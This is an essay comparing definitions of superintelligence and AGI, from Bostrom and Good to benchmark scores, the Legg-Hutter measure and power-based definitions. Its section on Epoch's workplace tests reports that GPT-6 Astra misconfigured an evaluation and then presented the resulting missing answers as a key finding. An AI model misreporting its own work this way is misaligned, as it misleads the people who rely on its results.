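# Defining Superintelligence by Power Rather Than by Benchmarks

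## What a definition of superintelligence is for

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level. The word could apply to an enhanced human brain, but nearly everyone now uses it to mean artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than people in nearly all domains. Forecasters predict when it will arrive, companies name it as their goal, and campaigners want to ban its development. These people do not all mean the same thing by the word, and they have no agreed way to tell whether a given AI qualifies.

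The idea of superintelligence predates the word. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the word "superintelligence" for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Most people now quote the definition in his later book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

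### The vague words in Bostrom's definition

"Greatly exceeds" doesn't specify by how much. Chess ratings measure how far a program is ahead of the world champion, but general wisdom has no such scale. It is also unclear whom the machine must exceed. The 1998 wording has "the best human brains", while the 2014 wording has only "humans", which could mean the typical adult, the leading specialist in each field, or everybody working together. In 1998 Bostrom did rule out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Under this wording, it is hard to say whether ten thousand copies of one AI working together would be an intellect or something more like a company.

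"Virtually all domains of interest" is looser still. It doesn't specify how many exceptions "virtually" allows or whose interest counts. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, conceded that the definition was vague and found a similar problem with "human-level AI". That phrase leaves unclear whether the machine must do everything people are paid for or only mental tasks, whether daydreaming counts as a mental task, and whether the machine can cost more than the worker it matches. If the test is whether machines have replaced most people in their jobs, farm machinery passed it long ago, since almost everyone used to farm. Grace also noted that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill will be much better at many of them, so the first "human-level" AI could already look superhuman.

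The definition can still be useful even though it is vague, just as the word "tall" is. The borderline hardly matters for a book about what a clear case of superintelligence would do to the world, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who has to decide whether a company may release a particular model.

### Capability, benchmark, generality, AGI and power

A capability is a system's ability to do a specified task, such as translating a German lease into English. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The bar exam for American lawyers has served as one. A good score is evidence of a capability, though sometimes only weakly. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned that a machine with a given exam score may not be able to do what a person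 with the same score could.

Generality is the breadth of tasks over which a system performs well, including tasks outside its training. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had almost no generality because it could only play chess. Researchers use the word in several senses. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight in machine learning alone, including variety of tasks, variety of goals, and success on data not seen in training. A system can easily be general in one sense and narrow in another. They also note that most papers do not define the term, even when their argument depends on it.

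Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as a single system that could do the work of anyone who sits at a computer, including bookkeepers and lawyers. Its exact meaning is disputed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as quoted by Science Friday. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's definition is narrower because it leaves out tasks nobody would pay for, such as writing sonnets for pleasure. It is also stricter in one respect, since it requires systems to outperform people rather than match them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the familiar abbreviation gives people a false impression that they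 agree, and that similar disputes surround "superintelligence".

Power is the ability to change the world in line with one's goals, including against opposition. A city council that can close a street to cars over shopkeepers' protests has power over that street. A chess program that never loses is very capable but has no power in this sense. Many people expect intelligence and power to go together. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth mainly to its brains rather than to muscles or teeth. That is an empirical claim, and including power in the definition of superintelligence is a further, disputed step.

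### What people want from a definition

A definition that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives three examples: a commission defining a border wants precision, a supreme court defining "person" wants fairness, and a mathematician defining "group" wants a concept that leads to new results. In 2020, the philosopher David Hitchcock included a less neutral purpose, advocating a position. People who define superintelligence mostly want to make clear what they are arguing about, forecast when it will arrive, set the point at which a rule applies, or warn of danger.

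Good's argument does not need a precise definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He defined it as a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, with human intelligence left far behind. The argument requires the definition to include machine design, but it does not require a way to recognize an ultraintelligent machine in a laboratory, which Good did not offer.

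Forecasters need to name a recognizable event so that others can check their forecasts afterwards. Bostrom reported a group of surveys in which AI researchers and others dated "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers put a 10% chance on its arrival by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Those dates apply to that definition, and changing "most" professions to "all", or "a typical person" to "the best human", would make it a different and harder question. The same surveys asked how much longer superintelligence would take, and the combined sample gave a 10% chance of it within two years and 75% within thirty. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone how much of the spread comes from different views of the technology and how much from different ideas of what would count. In a separate set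 of interviews, some researchers thought the notion of a "human level" was ill-defined or misleading.

A rule needs a condition that an official can check, preferably before any harm occurs. Hitchcock's example of a labor-force survey is a good model. Whoever drafts the survey has to write a question that separates the unemployed from other people without jobs, and the national unemployment rate then depends partly on that question. Similarly, the wording of a definition in an AI law determines which systems the law covers and may affect who is responsible for what they do. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing one regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". A drafter therefore has to choose a definition, and risks making it so wide that it covers harmless software or so narrow that a developer can design around it.

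A definition meant to serve as a warning has to pick out dangerous systems, even if they are bad at other things. One reader made this point early on, in the discussion under Grace's post, arguing that systems "quite deficient in some ways, relative to people" might still be extremely dangerous, and that checking whether a machine can do everything a person can is "not the correct test". Another reader replied that broadly human abilities are not necessary for concern but are sufficient for it. If both are right, as they may be, Bostrom's definition is a poor basis for a warning, because an AI may become dangerous some time before it exceeds people in virtually all domains. This is much of the appeal of defining superintelligence directly by power instead of by a long list of domains.

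### Stipulating a meaning and claiming a fact

When people stipulate a meaning, they say how they will use a word, without committing to how anyone used it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. By this definition, we can be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one. But the definition doesn't tell us whether raimexes exist or whether a particular creature is one. Those are factual questions, which a person can get wrong and evidence can help answer.

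Good's passage contains both kinds of statement. His definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any engineer at designing machines. It does not imply that an intelligence explosion would come next, although Good wrote "unquestionably". Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and the process might slow down. Nor does the definition imply that anyone will ever build such a machine, so a reader can accept it without accepting any prediction about the future.

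Dictionary-style definitions, by contrast, have to fit existing usage, and can be faulted when they don't. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a kind of definition between the two, which he called an explication. Its author keeps the central uses of a word, stipulates the rest, and defends the result as a "good thing to mean" for some purpose. Most serious definitions of superintelligence are best read as explications. They keep the core, which is ability far beyond the human, and fill in the rest to suit an argument, a forecast or a law. The objection that ordinary speakers use the word differently is therefore weak. It is much stronger to object that the definition fails at its purpose, or that its author has slipped a factual claim in with the stipulation. Philosophers have long known the second danger. The key step in Anselm's medieval proof that God exists, for example, is a definition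 of "God". Critics of power-based definitions similarly object that if "superintelligence" means AI able to overpower humanity, then superintelligence is dangerous by definition.

### A theorem-prover that cannot run a shop

Suppose an AI proves famous conjectures that have stumped mathematicians for generations but cannot keep a small shop profitable. Researchers call this "jaggedness", meaning that the AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier.

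The example is realistic. Computers have proved theorems since the early days of AI, when the Logic Theorist program proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and current systems do original mathematics. AI has done worse at running shops. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from late 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google started fifteen real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in capital, a bank account and 77 hours, with no human help allowed. All fifteen lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they made twelve sales. OpenAI's model did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

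Many human founders would also be losing money after three days, but longer trials have gone badly too. An AI named Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the takings. In 2025, Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of an office shop, which also lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

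Is the theorem-prover a superintelligence? Under Bostrom's definition the answer turns on whether shopkeeping is one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Other definitions give other answers:

- If the standard is test scores, the system may qualify, provided the tests are heavy on mathematics.
- If it is the ability to reach goals in many different environments, the failed shop counts against it.
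- If it is the ability to overpower humanity, neither the theorems nor the shop decides the matter, and one would have to know what the system could do against people who resisted it.
- If it is a list of specific dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, a single ability could put the system over the line however badly it keeps shop.
- If it is self-sufficiency or economic effect, a system that cannot earn the cost of its own electricity looks a long way off, unless its mathematics turns out to be worth a great deal to somebody.
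- If it is the wording of a bill, a law or a public appeal, the answer depends on what the drafters wrote.

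## Defining general intelligence by test scores

A broad exam is one way to decide whether a system is generally intelligent when it can prove theorems but runs a failing shop. People who write such exams mostly aim to define AGI, because they can compare a machine's score with those of human test-takers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also depends on this comparison, since nobody can show that a machine "greatly exceeds" human performance without measuring human performance.

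### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), an early attempt to define general intelligence by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person. The higher levels compare systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system at least matches the median, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. A system is narrow if it handles a well-defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classifies the best chess programs as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

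The scheme's top level for a general system is superintelligence, which it defines by performance as AI that beats every person across a wide range of tasks. This definition specifies whom the machine has to beat, which Bostrom left unclear. But Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to test, and suggested a benchmark that researchers would keep adding to. Until somebody builds one, two people can put the same model on different levels and neither can prove the other wrong.

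### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and specified what to test. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which most major clinical intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well.

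*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out the theory's three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure a mind, not its sensors or limbs, so they dropped the physical abilities and arrived at ten. Each is worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and a system counts as AGI at 100%. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

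| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
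| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

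The total score is the sum of the points earned for each ability. Each ability is divided into parts worth a few points, and each part has its own pass mark. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. To earn the two points for common sense, a model must exceed 85% on a benchmark about everyday physics and 80% on one about everyday morality, without a search engine. For science, the testers use Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. A top mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns one point, and top marks in two earn both, so a model can get full marks for science while knowing no chemistry.

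The standard is still high. A top score on these exams often puts a student in the top fifth of test takers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which a college degree does not guarantee. They also say that their examples are specific to English and that the cultural ones lean American.

As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33 coauthors of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

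### How a sum hides a zero

GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and none from long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something new and still have it later. If OpenAI raised every other ability to full marks and left memory unchanged, the model would score 90%. A second model with nine points out of ten on every ability would also score 90%, but unlike the first, it could remember new information from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, describe the lack of long-term memory as "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

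The sum lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another, and other kinds of average allow less of this. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, so it is too harsh to be much use. A milder option is to average the square roots of the ten scores and then square the result. The model with perfect marks and no memory then gets 81%, while the one with nine out of ten everywhere keeps its 90%. GPT-5 drops from 57% to 49%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines averages across a range of strictness and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

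The CHC theory doesn't determine which of these formulas is right or what the weights should be. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps five domains and gives half the weight to sensing and moving. A chatbot without a body could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' formula but no more than 50% under this one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, argues that although psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, people applying it to machines have to choose the weights and adapt the tests, and should disclose those choices.

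Strictly speaking, the choice of weights doesn't affect which systems count as AGI. Under any weights, a system must earn every point to score 100%, so one with a zero in memory can't qualify. The weights do matter for claims about partial progress, such as "GPT-5 is halfway to AGI", and for forecasts like Khoja's. A model at 95% could still be missing half of its long-term memory.

How much the zero matters in practice is also debatable. Developers compensate by giving models very long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once and reread its notes instead of remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and breaks down on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. But a forgetful person with a good notebook can do many jobs, and testing that person without the notebook would measure their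 memory more than their ability to work.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's other weaknesses but thought memory needed a breakthrough. There was little sign of one by July 2026, when *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, described a test in which models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Each model gets eight games to learn from and then two that count. Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from experience.

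### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models are not enough to show a trend, so people often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts hundreds of test results on one scale. The index addresses the problem of saturation, which occurs when leading models score too close to a benchmark's maximum for their results to be meaningfully different. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one can cover the whole period from early chatbots to current systems.

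The index links many benchmarks together, 41 of them as of June 2026 according to Epoch AI. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test. The middling model's two results show how much harder the second test is, which makes the old and new models comparable even though they never sat the same exam. Formally, Epoch fits a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark, so that

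$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Epoch AI's index rates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability behind many particular skills. Whether AI has one such ability is a separate dispute.

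In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index, higher than expected from the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it soon afterwards. Like the AGI Score, the index combines uneven abilities into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, 166 overall, then the highest score of any model. It scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

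The index can show that one model is ahead of another, but no value on it marks human level, let alone superintelligence. Epoch says that a value means nothing by itself. The AGI Score does have a human standard, but it can't measure anything above it, so a system that had only just reached 100% and one that was vastly better would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

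### Saturation and training toward the test

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, got nearly perfect scores on two tests designed to be very hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived.

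ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle test, was more careful. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, it saw a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a saturated benchmark is not proof of general intelligence. MindStudio also noticed that OpenAI had run Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and had compared the result with older models tested under less favorable conditions. The adapter may fairly reflect how people use the product, but the unequal conditions make the jump between models hard to interpret.

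A high score can also come from preparation. In the crudest case, called contamination, a developer trains a model on the test questions or near copies of them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way, and advise testers to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones. A model that has memorized the answers should do noticeably worse on the changed questions.

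Rephrasing doesn't help when a developer has trained a model on thousands of fresh problems of the same type. The model really can solve them, but its score is not good evidence of its other abilities. If a person does well at a kind of puzzle they have never practiced, we can reasonably guess that they will be quick at other things. The guess is much weaker if they have drilled that puzzle for a year. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks and that its index may overrate some models as a result. It sees some evidence that companies with freely downloadable models do this more aggressively.

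Hendrycks and colleagues tried to limit the problem by defining tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. A good result on a named benchmark is usually necessary to show that a system can do a task, but not sufficient, and testers can swap in better tests as they appear. This approach is sensible, but it makes the scores less precise because testers grade much of the exam by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores.

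### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has also checked scores against useful work by testing models on its own staff's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye described the method in October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). They took jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and gave them to six leading models. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded each result against a list of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could comfortably hand the task over to the AI.

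The best two models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because models tend to get credit for the easier items on the list. They also count 65% as a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

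*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the same kind of test on newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly equal scores on Epoch's index, but on Epoch's work Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

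No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove whatever AI can do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look inadequate. The 17-point gap is more informative because both models faced the same tasks.

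Fable 5.2's higher score doesn't show that it is better than GPT-6.2 Astra at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked Astra above Fable on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, although it found Astra bad at software engineering. Both results can be right. Two models with the same index score may be good at different jobs, so an employer choosing between them learns little from the index.

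Other comparisons show a wider gap between test scores and finished work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5, with its AGI Score of 57%, completed only 1.7% of them. The best AI at the time completed 2.5%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that, on a test that simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Fable 5 met the highest share of requirements but met all of them on just 3% of tasks. Much of this gap comes from counting only complete successes. A report can meet nine requirements out of ten and still be useless to the client because of one serious error.

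### The case for a test, and its own circularity

Defining general intelligence by test scores is useful mainly because a system can fail the test. If an executive announces that AGI has arrived, anyone can check whether the model remembers what they told it the day before. The review of AGI definitions found that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues examined, the leading products of their day, do not meet even that group's own standard of a well-educated adult, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. Tests also let people who disagree about the future find out whether they disagree about facts, and they make it possible to show that a forecast such as Khoja's for 2028 is wrong, which is not possible for many predictions about AGI.

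Tests that are easy to repeat tend to be further from real work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human judges of freelance projects with an AI judge, and concludes that the humans are still necessary. One of its examples is a bathroom design by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The picture of the finished room looked good, but the model had made it with an image generator, and someone had to open the file to find that the 3D design the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

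A definition by test scores can also become circular. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. If AGI just means a score of 100%, calling a system AGI only restates its score. People who announce that a system is AGI usually mean that it could do what an educated adult can do in an office or a laboratory, which is a factual claim and needs its own evidence. Psychologists have spent decades checking how well people's test scores predict success at school and at work, but those results don't automatically carry over to machines. Someone who can retell a story half an hour later can usually remember an appointment as well, because both depend on the same human memory. An AI may have been built or trained to do one without the other.

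## Defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals

One way to avoid the gap between exam scores and real work is to define intelligence by success at reaching goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Many of these describe someone succeeding at something in surroundings they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed the definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. They left out memory, reasoning and the other abilities that exams test, because these are only means to success and a machine might succeed by other means.

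Intelligence defined this way is very close to power, the ability to change the world in line with one's goals. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes Legg and Hutter's idea as an agent's "power to optimize the world according to its preferences". Anyone who adopts the definition has therefore brought in something like power before discussing superintelligence.

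### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns the reward differs between environments, so the same setup can represent chess, a maze or a job.

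In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
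- μ (mu) is one environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways the interaction could go. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
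- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents.

| Complexity K | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
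|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.525** | **0.475** |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475. A ranks higher, although B does three times as well in two of the three environments. If all three environments counted equally, B would rank higher, with an average of 0.57 against A's 0.43.

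There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. If a question on an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would get no credit. Agents that prefer simple explanations will do well, on average, in a collection of environments weighted toward simplicity.

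*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Weighting environments by simplicity has odd consequences for practical abilities. A real shop, with its customers and suppliers, would take a very long program to describe, so its weight is practically zero. The theorem-prover that cannot run a shop would lose almost no points for that failure alone. It would lose many only if the same weakness showed up in many simpler environments. Legg and Hutter make a related point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which scores very low because it can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. It scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

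The weights also depend on the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be longer in another, which changes K. If a different language reversed the three complexities in the example, B would beat A by about 0.51 to 0.26. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem but expect it to matter little for highly intelligent machines. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter had no principled way to choose a language.

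Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition and left the test for later, suggesting that testers could try an agent on a large random sample of environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal but uncomputable agent that weighs every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the best action. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale, and wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well, since so much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. The formula therefore has a maximum but no mark for human level, so nobody can use it to tell when an AI is far above that level.

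### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, use a similar definition in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn another kind of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering toward a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual can. Stockfish, a chess program, steers the board toward checkmate whatever a human opponent tries.

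Predictions can be scored objectively, but the scoring rule has to reward honest probabilities. Suppose an AI thinks one of two outcomes has an 80% chance, and its score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it honestly answers 80% and 20%, it averages 0.68. If it exaggerates and puts 100% on the likelier outcome, it averages 0.8, so this rule encourages overconfidence. Scoring the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because an AI that gives the true outcome a probability of zero scores minus infinity, and honest probabilities do best on average. Minds with the same information therefore tend to agree as they get better at prediction.

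Steering has no such standard, because someone first has to choose a destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. An observer can't tell whether a person who orders a pineapple pizza has steered well without knowing whether they like pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a large part of why AI is dangerous, since making a system more capable improves its predictions but doesn't automatically point it at a destination that people would like.

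In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring steering by the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. If a shopkeeper could arrange the stock in 1,024 ways, and only four, including the chosen one, would sell as well or better, that fraction is one in 256. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, so the shopkeeper exerted eight bits of "optimization power". Each further bit halves the fraction.

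The bits measure how rare a good outcome is, which doesn't always match how hard it is to find. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) gave the example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbors differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the task counts for 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts for fewer bits and is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the shortcut, and would be harder than the second for a searcher trying sequences at random. That is true, but seeing shortcuts is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

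Steering sounds even more like power than reaching goals does, since a strong steerer gets the outcome it wants even when others want a different one. Still, this ability can be limited to one domain. The chess engine Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but it can't stop a losing opponent from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they chose a meaning for "intelligence" and don't object to other people using the word differently.

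### Patel's objection

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

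Defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts avoids this result but breaks the link between intelligence and power, because the most powerful people are not the best at abstract thought. As Patel puts it, "The physicists are not running the world." He argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, not because the president is better than anyone else at working out plans. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this kind of progress brings much power.

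Patel instead focuses on groups, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. By analogy, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is a better model than a single AI outthinking everyone. The national comparison is weak evidence, since prosperity also pays for the schools and nutrition that raise test scores. But the Trevithick example doesn't depend on that comparison, because an invention can make a country rich without doing much for the inventor.

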